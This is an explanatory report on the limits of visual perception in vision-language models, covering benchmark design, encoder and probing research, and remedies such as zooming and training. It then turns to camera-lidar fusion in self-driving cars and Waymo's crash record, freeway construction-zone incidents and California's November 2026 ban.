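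Conversely, missing knowledge can look like poor perception, because a model can see an object clearly and not know its name, like the people who couldn't name ImageNet's terriers. WorldVQA separates the two by testing whether models can name the particular things they are shown, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor perception. BabyVision and HumanSightBench largely avoid the problem by using tasks that don't require specialist knowledge, such as counting rings.

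### How the choice of questions widens the gap

HumanSightBench scores don't measure everyday error rates, because the questions were chosen partly for being hard for models. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three adults independently answered it correctly and none of them found it ambiguous. They then removed questions that models already handled well, but they don't disclose which models they used, how well a model had to do, or how many questions they dropped.

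The choice of which questions to keep can greatly widen the measured gap between people and a model. Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions, of which people answer 970 correctly and a model answers 950, a gap of two percentage points. The researchers then drop 900 questions that the model gets right, so it now scores 50 out of the remaining 100. If they also drop the questions that people disagree about, the human score rises to nearly 100%. The gap is now about 50 percentage points, though neither the people nor the model has changed.

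Credit for one success in three tries pushes the other way. If a model has the same chance p of answering each question correctly, and its tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³.

For this to equal 65.6%, p has to be about 30%. If instead the model always repeats its first answer, p is 65.6%. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single try is probably between those figures. For counting, the same calculation gives a range from 10% to 27.5%.

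Reading text and interpreting charts and shapes make up 71% of the questions in HumanSightBench, and counting makes up less than 5%. The same models would have scored lower overall on a benchmark with more counting.

Selecting for difficulty is common and often sensible, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. The questions in PerceptionBench (July 2026) are based on the ways models have failed on other benchmarks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with specialised vision systems, also prioritises benchmarks on which current models still have room to improve.

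*Humanity's Sixth Sense* selected its questions differently, keeping only the 522 of 3,466 on which every reviewer agreed. Reviewers rejected most of the others because the answer was directly visible or open to dispute, not because models could solve them. Requiring agreement raises the human score, but it doesn't lower the models' scores the way removing questions they can solve would. BabyVision's questions also had to be approved by experts, but models didn't have to fail them. The gaps of about 40 points on these two benchmarks are therefore better evidence of a real weakness than HumanSightBench's overall score, though neither benchmark is a random sample of what people look at in a day.

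*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, shows how different the results can look on simpler questions. Its 544 questions, some with images and some only text, are meant to be so easy that a wrong answer is embarrassing. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers also selected questions that models got wrong, but less strictly, requiring only that at least one of five models get the original version of a question wrong at least once in four tries.

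The top five models answered 96% to 98% of these correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when models had to be consistently right across all four variants and repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from the models tested, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

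This is probably closer to what an ordinary user would notice in late 2026, when a model is nearly always right about simple pictures but occasionally and unpredictably wrong. That is good enough for someone asking about a holiday photograph, but not reliable enough for unsupervised use in any job where one error in 30 would do harm.

### What models can now do

Models have improved on some practical visual tasks as fast as on the puzzles. The research group Epoch AI deliberately misassembled three pieces of IKEA furniture and took 60 photographs at different stages. The model gets a photograph, the official instructions, and tools for enlarging the image and running code, and has to say whether there is a mistake and at which step. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025, by Claude Opus 4.5, to 80% in September 2026, by GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*.

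GPT-6 Astra typically took about three minutes per photograph, which is fast enough for a customer trying to fix a wobbly bookcase but far too slow for a robot in the middle of assembling one. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models nearly always assumed there was a mistake and searched for it, whereas earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI often found none. Either tendency can lead a model to the right answer on many photographs without inspecting them properly.

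Scientific images are harder for models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports results on 161 tasks in which models interpret such images, again with tools. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in November, 64%, and solved 103 of the tasks on all three tries. Inspecting the images more did not reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

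The table lists the best scores for a range of abilities. The rows are not directly comparable, because Su and colleagues counted one success in three tries as a pass, while Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues averaged the results of all tries. "Selected" means three people had to solve each question before it entered the benchmark, so there is no separate human score. The figure for stacked blocks dates from January, and newer models may well have beaten it.

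| Ability | Best score | People | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns in grids | 92.6% | Selected | Su and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Recognising shapes | 89.9% | Selected | Su and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Tracing lines | 84.0% | Selected | Su and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Finding furniture assembly mistakes | 80% | Not reported | IT之家, September 2026 |
| Recognising mirror images | 79.7% | Selected | Su and colleagues, November 2026 |
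| Reading charts | 78.7% | Selected | Su and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Reading individual characters | 66.9% | Selected | Su and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Interpreting scientific images | 64% | Not reported | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |
| Inferring causes and what happens before or after | 58.2% | 97.0% | Guo and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Judging orientation and other viewpoints | 56.5% | Selected | Su and colleagues, November 2026 |
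| Judging fit, reach and hidden objects | 53.6% | 94.9% | Guo and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Understanding social situations | 46.1% | 89.1% | Guo and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Counting objects | 27.5% | Selected | Su and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Counting stacked blocks | 20.5% | 100% | Chen and colleagues, January 2026 |

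## Why do vision-language models miss what people see?

A vision-language model can lose a detail at several points between the pixels and its answer. The software may shrink the image until an object is too small to make out, the model may fail to pick out a shape even when it covers plenty of pixels, or it may pick out the shape but not use it in its answer. Researchers have found clear cases of each, so no single explanation covers all the failures on tests such as BabyVision and HumanSightBench.

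### From pixels to an answer

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts that most publicly downloadable models share. A visual encoder, usually a vision transformer, produces a list of numbers for each patch of the image. Usually, each group of four neighbouring patches is then merged into one. A small network called a projector converts the resulting lists into visual tokens, which have the same form that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as a single sequence and writes its answer.

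The language model is usually the largest part of a vision-language model. In a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, it has 1.7 billion parameters, while the vision encoder has about 300 million. The encoder normally doesn't receive the user's question, so it has to represent the whole image in the same way whether the question is about a bus or the number on its side.

Suppose an image 1,024 pixels square is split into patches 16 pixels square, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Merging them two by two leaves 1,024 tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A distant traffic light 10 pixels square fills just under a tenth of a token's area, and the token's list of numbers also has to represent whatever surrounds the light.

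### Too few tokens for small objects

Larger images don't necessarily help, because each model accepts a limited number of tokens per image and the software shrinks anything bigger. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure an object by its width in tokens,

S = ms/t,

where m is its width in the original image in pixels, s is the factor by which the image shrinks, and t is the width of a token in pixels. One of their architectural drawings was 11,236 pixels wide, with symbols 74 pixels across. Fitting it into 2,500 tokens shrinks it to about 17% of its original width, so each symbol is 74 × 0.17 / 32 = 0.4 tokens wide.

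The researchers sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, asking them to mark every copy of a given symbol. The share of copies that the models found rose gradually with S. The width at which a model found half the copies ranged from less than 0.3 to 1.28 tokens across the models.

The number of symbols to find in each request also mattered. With symbol size held constant, Qwen3-VL found both symbols when there were two but only 22% of them when there were 96. This may partly explain why models count badly, although GPT-6.1 showed no such drop even with 324 symbols in a simple test image.

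In *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used text-reading tests to show that small size, poor image quality and surrounding clutter each reduce accuracy independently. Moving an object by a few pixels could also reduce accuracy sharply. A plausible reason is that the move puts a patch boundary through the middle of a letter.

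However, the number of tokens is only part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 4 can reliably find much smaller symbols than Gemini 3.8, although both receive about 1,090 tokens per image. To find at least 90% of the symbols with at least 90% of its marks correct, Gemini 3.8 needed symbols 0.76 tokens wide, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29. The traffic light in the example is 0.31 tokens wide, so a good enough model might find it, at least against a simple background.

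### Shapes the encoder doesn't pick out

Many visual encoders learned by matching images to captions. A caption might mention a castle on a hill but is unlikely to describe the arrangement of its windows, so this training does little to make an encoder record such details.

In *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 15 models from mid-2025 or earlier the Turing Eye Test. Its four tasks use words hidden in the shapes of a landscape, characters distorted in 3D, characters made of coloured dots like those on a colour-blindness test, and Chinese characters fused together. Nearly all the models scored 0% on their first try, and none exceeded 5% on any task even with 32 tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "castle" when asked for the word hidden in one of the scenes.

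Gao and colleagues then trained different parts of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three of the tasks:

| Part trained | Hidden words | 3D characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Projector only | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Visual encoder only | 87% | 94% | 87% |
| Everything | 90% | 95% | 77% |

This is the best evidence that the encoder is the weak point for such pictures. It doesn't prove that the original encoder discarded the characters, because training may have rearranged information it already held into a form the language model could use. Either way, training the language model alone did not help.

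*HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could read two-character strings drawn in coloured dots. The best, GPT-4.1, read 33.6% of the two-digit numbers and 3% of the strings that mixed letters and digits. It read the same numbers perfectly when they were plain white on black. Sixteen adults read 99.4% of the dotted numbers and 93.3% of the mixed strings. ResNet-50, a small convolutional network, scored 96.5% and 94.5% on the same two tasks after training on 2,000 of the images.

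The ResNet-50 result shows that the dots contain enough information for a modest network to learn to read them. But comparing it with vision-language models isn't fair, because ResNet-50 was trained on this exact task and could give only two-character answers. Grover and colleagues also trained a vision-language model, Gemma-3-4B, on 500 of the images. It still read none of the dot patterns, and its accuracy on plain characters fell from 80% to zero. They suspect a fundamental limit of the architecture. But Gao and colleagues reached 87% on very similar pictures by training the encoder, so the Gemma trial was more likely too small or adjusted the wrong parameters.

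Both tests also give evidence against lost resolution as a general explanation. When Grover and colleagues shrank their images from 900 pixels to 300, GPT-4.1's score on numbers rose from 34% to 49%, although they used only 100 images at each size. Most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested on smaller pictures also read more of the hidden words. *SemVink* (2025) found the same effect and attributed it to background detail, which draws a model's attention away from the overall shape.

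### Information that is present but unused

In other cases the encoder does record what the model needs. Researchers check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, using weights learned from examples with known answers. Because a probe can do so little processing of its own, its success means the information was already there in an accessible form.

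In 2024, vision-language models often failed to judge the position of two circles or count how often two lines crossed. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) applied probes to two small models, and the probes solved both tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy using the encoder's output, both before and after the projector. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found a similar gap for the slant of textured surfaces, which models judge badly. Probes on the visual tokens accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in slant, depending on how slant was defined. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also reports cases in which the language model already has the visual information a task requires.

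Theodoridis and colleagues used probes to follow information through every layer of five small models, one of them in two versions. They chose small models because the computers in cars can't run large ones. A driving simulator produced street scenes identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present.

Probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly up to 20 metres away but less well at 30 to 50 metres, and they mostly failed to identify which way she was walking. With a truck 5 metres ahead, a probe on the last layer of InternVL3.5 identified almost perfectly which indicator was flashing, while the model's own answers were close to chance.

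The researchers call a failure perceptual when a probe can't find the information at the last layer, and cognitive when the probe finds it but the model still answers wrongly. Failures on the pedestrian's direction were mostly perceptual, while those on the truck's indicator were cognitive. A better encoder would do little to fix the indicator failures, because the information had already reached the last layer. Training the model to link visual information to words more reliably might help.

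A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, and finding information doesn't show that the model uses it. Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether a model uses what a probe finds by adding the probe's weights to the numbers inside the model, or subtracting them, while it described a scene. This could make a pedestrian disappear from the description while the rest stayed accurate, so the model appears to use that information. The method did not work for walking direction.

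The encoder and language model can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In one model, probes detected distant pedestrians much better at the end of the language model than at its start, probably because the language model has access to the question. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) is further reason not to blame the encoder alone.

### Expectations that override the picture

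Language models learn which words and facts usually go together, and this knowledge can outweigh what the image shows. On HumanSightBench, models read a misspelled word as if it were spelled correctly, as most people have probably done when proofreading.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested vision-language models on classic optical illusions and altered versions of them. In one illusion, two equal lines look unequal. Lengthening one of the lines makes "they are equal" the wrong answer. Many models gave the same answer before and after such changes. A high score on the original illusions may therefore show only that a model has memorized the usual answer.

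Misleading expectations can't explain why models failed on coloured dots, because nothing about a field of dots makes 26 a more likely answer than 62. Expectations better explain confident mistakes about familiar things.

### Details without a name

The language model may also lose details it has no word for. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a point or shape in one image and asked models which of four points or shapes in a second image matched it. Some had common names, such as a bicycle's pedal or a star, while others had none, such as the joint between two tubes of the bicycle's frame or a randomly generated squiggle.

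The largest Qwen3-VL model tested, with 8 billion parameters, correctly matched 99.7% of common shapes but only 57.1% of squiggles. Random guessing would score 25%. When the researchers ignored the model's answers and directly compared the numbers it computed internally for each squiggle, the closest match was correct 86.1% of the time, so the model held more information about the squiggles than its answers showed.

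They then taught a smaller version names for the squiggles, such as "brick" and "cup". Its accuracy rose from 29% to 86%, and it would reason that two squiggles matched because both were bricks. Direct training on 1,000 pairs of images, without names, raised accuracy to 99.3%, and the model could then match squiggles and mazes it had never seen. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that relying on names is a shortcut learned in training, not a limit of the architecture.

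*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning from words with reasoning from pictures. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of photographs with one missing, and the model has to work out the rule and choose the missing photograph from four. When given a description such as "3 blue globes" in place of each photograph, GPT-5 solved 85% of the puzzles whose rule involved one property and 66% of those that combined several. With the photographs, it solved about 50% of the one-property puzzles and 34–37% of the others.

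So GPT-5 could often work out the rule but struggled to extract the facts from the pictures. The gap overstates this problem, though, because a description also leaves out irrelevant details. Someone who sees three blue globes also sees the table, the lighting and the angle, and has to decide which details matter.

GPT-5's accuracy on single photographs varied by property. It identified the colour 97.6% of the time and the count 94.2%, but the direction an object faced only 49.6%. Even small error rates add up over a whole puzzle, which has eight photographs in the grid and four possible answers. If a model counts correctly in 94.2% of photographs and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 12 right only about 49% of the time (0.942¹²). Not every mistake would lead to a wrong choice, but a model that identifies the contents of single photographs fairly accurately can still fail many puzzles.

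### Finding the cause of a particular error

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, published in July, tried to identify what went wrong each time a model failed. They asked four publicly downloadable models factual questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. Suppose the question is what year the actor in a photograph was born. The researchers ran the following checks:

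1. Does the model recognise the actor? It has to say yes to his name and no to three others.
2. If not, did it recognise him before the researchers degraded the image? If it did, the cause is poor visual evidence. Otherwise, the actor is unknown to the model.
3. If it recognises him, does it answer the question correctly?
4. If not, does it answer correctly when the question includes his name? If it does, the model knows the fact but couldn't recall it from the picture. If it still fails, the researchers count the fact as unknown.

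The most common problem was usually that the models didn't know the relevant facts. This happened on about 37% of all questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 51–64% of those about plants and animals. In another 13–21% of cases, naming the subject was enough to get the right answer. The models failed to recognise the subject in 6–26%. Much of what looks like poor sight on such questions is therefore missing knowledge, but these shares are weak evidence about tasks such as following a line, which require no facts.

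Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answered. On the measure they used, a perfect score is 100, and the score for random guessing depends on how common each outcome is. The probes scored 97 at telling degraded images from unknown subjects, where guessing scores 31. But they scored only 53.5 at telling facts the model didn't know from facts it couldn't recall, where guessing scores 49.8.

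The researchers then used the predictions to choose whether GPT-5 should repair the image, identify the subject, rewrite the question or supply facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases, the largest share of the gain came from questions where GPT-5 supplied missing facts, so the gain reflects GPT-5's knowledge as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

The categories are also uncertain, and Vo and colleagues describe their labels as practical diagnoses rather than proof of what caused each error. A model may recognise an animal well enough to accept its name but not well enough to recall its habitat. The degraded images had artificial blur, noise and compression, so the score of 97 may not apply to a photograph where a van hides half the subject.

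### Which remedies work?

Zooming in is the obvious remedy when models miss small objects. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) examined whether models miss small details because they can't locate them or because they can't make them out. It found that models often attend to the right place, so software can use their attention to choose where to crop.

Shi and colleagues instead split the whole image into overlapping pieces. Each object had to be at least 1.5 tokens wide and no smaller than in the undivided image. The overlap was as wide as one object, so that anything on a border appeared whole in at least one piece. On 34 architectural drawings, this had the following effect on the share of symbols found:

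| Model | Whole drawing | Split into pieces | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97% | 100% | 8.6 times |
| Gemini 4 | 85% | 98% | 7.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 92% | 5.2 times |
| Gemini 3.8 | 62% | 90% | 7.6 times |
| Qwen3-VL | 37% | 56% | 6.1 times |

The gains for the two Gemini models and Qwen3-VL were statistically significant, but those for GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were not. Splitting did not help GPT-6.1 on a set of floor plans, where it went from 63% to 61%. Making every object twice as wide in tokens also takes four times as many tokens.

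Splitting a drawing carelessly can make a model find fewer of its symbols. One common method resizes every image so that the symbols are 44 pixels wide before cutting it up. On a small drawing whose symbols were already larger than that, this shrank them, and the share GPT-5.4 found fell from 100% to 75%. GPT-5.6 did better when it chose its own crops, zooming in about 11 times per drawing, than when it was given fixed pieces. But Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL often put their marks in the wrong place after zooming.

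Marking an image, for example by adding a grid or numbering objects during counting, may help a model keep its place. Shi and colleagues cite reports that such marks improve counting and pointing. But they also prove that marking an image that has already been shrunk adds no information about the objects in it, so a grid drawn over a blurred symbol doesn't make the symbol clearer. A crop from the original image can restore the lost detail.

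Training on perception has produced the largest gains, but not on every task. It worked almost completely on the Turing Eye Test and on squiggles. Training on squiggles also improved the smaller Qwen3-VL's face matching by 16 points, which suggests the model had learned something more general. But accuracy fell to 61% on the most complicated squiggles.

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues had less success with tasks such as choosing the piece that fills a gap in a photograph. They trained a small Qwen model on 100,000 images for each type of task, and its average score rose from 24.5%, roughly chance, to 43.7%. Five people averaged 90.4%. Training may have worked better on the squiggles because the model's internal representations already distinguished them fairly well, so it only had to learn to use that information.

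Longer reasoning helps mainly when the model can put what it sees into words. On the VisRes puzzles with a single rule, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised one Qwen3 model's accuracy from 28% to 47%. GPT-5 gained only three points from more reasoning on those puzzles and about one point on the tasks that test perception more directly. Shahgir and colleagues found that reasoning raised the smallest Qwen3-VL's accuracy on common shapes from 54% to 97%, but lowered the largest model's accuracy on squiggles from 57% to 38%, because the model invented descriptions of shapes it couldn't name and then reasoned from those.

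## How do cars and robots fuse their sensors, and is it good enough to act alone?

Self-driving cars now combine most of their sensor data inside neural networks, which learn from examples how to merge the readings. This works well enough for Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to run driverless taxis on city streets, where they have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But California banned them from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into roadworks. In some of Waymo's best-documented mistakes, the car detected the problem but then did the wrong thing.

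### Fusion inside a neural network

A Kalman filter works only if engineers specify how accurate each sensor is. A neural network instead learns from labelled driving scenes how to combine the sensor readings, though its designers still have to choose where in the network to merge them.

Early fusion joins the data before the main network processes them. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how two ways of doing this lose information. In the first, software projects the lidar points into the camera image, which gives some pixels a distance. But neighbouring pixels may belong to a pedestrian 12 metres away and a bus 40 metres away, and a network built for flat images treats them as close together. In the second, software attaches camera features to each lidar point. A 32-beam lidar leaves wide gaps between its points, so fewer than 5% of the camera features match a point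 and the software discards the rest.

Late fusion merges the detectors' finished lists of boxes. Engineers can train and test each detector separately, but faint signals that the detectors discard never reach the merging step.

Intermediate fusion merges features, but camera and lidar features have different layouts. Camera features are arranged by row and column in the image, and lidar features by position in space, so entries with the same index don't generally describe the same place. The usual solution is to convert both to a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above.

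### One system, step by step

BEVFusion, which Liu and colleagues built mostly at MIT, takes images from six cameras and a scan from one lidar. It works as follows:

1. An image network turns each picture of 256 × 704 pixels into a grid of 32 × 88 features, so each feature summarises a patch eight pixels square.
2. For every feature, the network estimates how likely the object is to be at each of 118 distances, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps.
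3. The software copies the feature to all 118 points along the camera's line of sight and multiplies each copy by the probability of that distance. With six cameras, this makes 6 × 32 × 88 × 118, or about two million, points.
4. It divides the ground into squares, for example 40 centimetres wide, and adds up the features in each one, ignoring height.
5. A second network extracts features from the lidar points and flattens them onto a map of the same area.
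6. The software stacks the two maps, and a convolutional network processes them together. Its filters cover several squares at once, so it can correct small misalignments.
7. The last layers produce the answers. One set gives each object's position, size, direction and speed, and another labels parts of the map as road, crossing, lane divider and so on.

Suppose the image network recognises a pedestrian and estimates a 0.6 probability that the distance is 12 metres and a 0.3 probability that it is 40 metres. The camera map then has a strong pedestrian feature at 12 metres and a weaker one at 40. The lidar map has a surface at 12 metres in that direction and nothing at 40, so the layers that process both maps can learn to keep the feature at 12 metres and drop the one at 40. The object's identity comes mostly from the camera, and its position mostly from the lidar.

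Step 4 used to take more than half a second, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels over 10 metres. The cameras don't move relative to the car, so Liu and colleagues calculated in advance which square each point belongs to. They also found a faster way to add up the features, and the two changes cut the step to 12 milliseconds. The whole system processed 8.4 frames a second on a desktop graphics card.

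They tested it on nuScenes, a public driving benchmark with about 40,000 labelled moments. The detection score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more objects of ten kinds with fewer false alarms. The map score is the area where the system's labels and the correct labels overlap, as a percentage of the area that either covers.

| Sensors used by BEVFusion | Detecting objects | Labelling the map |
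|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 33.3 | 56.6 |
| Lidar only | 57.6 | 48.6 |
| Both | 66.4 | 62.7 |

Fusion beat the better single sensor by 8.8 points on detection and 6.1 on the map. Which sensor is better depends on the task. Lidar is good at finding solid objects, but a camera more easily picks up lane dividers, which are paint on a flat road.

These figures come from a shortened training run. The full BEVFusion system scored 70.2 for detection on the official test set, compared with 60.3 for CenterPoint, a leading lidar-only system, and 52.8 for SECOND, an older one. In rain, BEVFusion scored 69.9 and CenterPoint 59.2. CenterPoint's score fell from 62.8 by day to 35.4 at night, even though lidar doesn't need daylight. The night scenes probably contain a different mix of objects, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of darkness.

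Researchers were still building on BEVFusion in 2026, four years after it appeared. Much of the newer work focuses more on maintaining scores when a sensor fails than on raising them in good conditions.

### Blank, blinded and badly aimed sensors

A fused network can come to depend on one sensor during training. Suppose a simple network adds a camera score to a lidar score and converts the sum into a probability p that a pedestrian is present. With the usual training method, the correction to each score is proportional to

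y − p,

where y is 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if there isn't. Early in training p is about 0.5, so for a real pedestrian both scores get a correction of 0.5. If the lidar half learns faster and raises p to 0.98 by itself, the correction falls to 0.02 for the camera half as well, although that half has learned very little. The network then does well until the lidar fails.

A common remedy is to blank out a sensor at random during training so that the network learns to work without it. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this with a probability of 15%, then tested the system with one kind of sensor missing. The system kept 85.2% of its detection score without cameras but only 67.3% without lidar. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found the same pattern in BEVFusion, which performed well when the cameras were obscured but much worse when the lidar was.

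This doesn't prove that training neglected the cameras. In the table above, lidar alone reached 87% of the fused score and cameras alone reached 50%, so we should expect a large difference simply because the two sensors measure different things. If anything, MambaFusion's cameras did better than that comparison would predict, though the systems differ in too many ways to be sure. A proper test would blank out the lidar in a fused network and compare the result with a similar network trained on cameras alone. If the fused network did much worse, that would show its training had neglected the cameras.

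A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong data can do more harm than a blank one, which is easy to notice. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) identifies cases in which fusing a corrupted sensor is worse than using one good sensor alone. When systems had to assign every part of a 3D scene to a category and an object, sensor failures and calibration drift lowered the scores of leading systems by 5 to 16 points.

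In BEVFusion, for example, drift matters because the table that assigns points to squares is correct only while the cameras stay in position. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, its features for an object 50 metres away land about two squares away from where they should. The filters in step 6 may correct that, but they are unlikely to correct an error of five degrees.

The system in *Perception Beyond the Visible* estimates how reliable the camera features are and gives them less weight when they look unreliable. This is a learned version of inverse-variance weighting in which the variance changes from moment to moment. When sensors failed, the system's score fell by 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for a strong existing system. When the researcher rotated the sensors out of alignment, it still scored 4.5 to 12.6 points higher than competing systems.

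Other remedies change one part of an existing network. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network after the fusion step to suppress the damaged areas of the map. This improved detection by 4.4 points in low light but by only 1.2 when cameras dropped out. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) replaces the fusion step with one that can handle a missing or corrupted sensor, and reports large gains in simulated extreme weather.

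Nearly all of these tests use faults that the researchers chose beforehand. *SARFusion* (2026) criticises earlier methods for concentrating on such faults and proposes choosing between camera, lidar and fused features separately for each object. That should help when, for example, mud covers one corner of a lens, but the software still has to detect that the corner is bad.

### 3.6 wrong frames an hour

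At ten frames a second, software that reads 99.99% of frames correctly still gets 3.6 of them wrong every hour.

Tracking over time removes most isolated errors. If a pedestrian is missing from one frame, the software can predict her position and keep tracking her until the next detection. Suppose the car loses her only after three wrong frames in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. At 36,000 frames an hour, that would happen about once in 28 million hours.

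But errors in successive frames are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first is usually still in view. Suppose the frame after a wrong one is also wrong 90% of the time. Errors then come in runs of ten frames on average, so 3.6 wrong frames an hour means 0.36 runs an hour. Of those runs, 81% (0.9²) last at least three frames. The car would lose a pedestrian about once every three and a half hours, even though its accuracy per frame hasn't changed.

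A second type of sensor helps for the same reason and has the same limit. Suppose a camera and a lidar each record 10 frames per second and miss a pedestrian in one frame out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss her in the same frame about once in 2,800 hours. If just 1% of the camera's misses happen in fog that also blinds the lidar, this happens about once in 28 hours. How often the sensors fail together is therefore much more informative than the accuracy of each one, and miles on real roads are better evidence of it than any benchmark of separate frames, since no such benchmark measures it well.

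### Waymo's record on city streets

By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

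| Injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. In most of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

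The table uses Waymo's own analysis, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides a separate one, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

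Both comparisons are with average drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones, rather than with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and its main cities get hardly any snow. The human figures also leave out freeways.

A crash record measures the whole system, including planning, caution and the operator's choice of streets, so it doesn't show how accurate perception is on its own. But it does put an upper limit on how often perception errors lead to injuries. At an average of 20 mph, one injury crash per 1.5 million miles is one per 75,000 hours or so of driving, or about one per 2.7 billion frames at ten frames a second. Software that was right 99.99% of the time would get about 270,000 of those frames wrong. Either Waymo's perception is far more accurate than that, or nearly all its errors are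 harmless or corrected in time, and probably both are true.

Perception is therefore reliable enough for the cars to drive unsupervised on these streets in these conditions. But they are not completely on their own, because remote staff can advise the software when it is stuck.

### Off the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Most of a freeway is simpler than a city street, with no pedestrians or junctions, but mistakes happen at much higher speed.

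Waymo's driverless cars have had trouble with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with America's road-safety regulator, lists six events in April 2026 in which the cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 cars in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

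The update did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The November events followed both earlier restrictions and Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

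The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the fix the next day. The filing covers 11 events involving closed lanes since the start of October, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. None caused a collision or an injury.

The absence of injuries in a couple of dozen events doesn't show that the ban was excessive, because it is weak evidence that the next event would be harmless. Construction zones have people on foot where a car at freeway speed would normally meet none. The good record on city streets is also weak evidence, since it includes few situations like this.

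### Did the car miss it or misjudge it?

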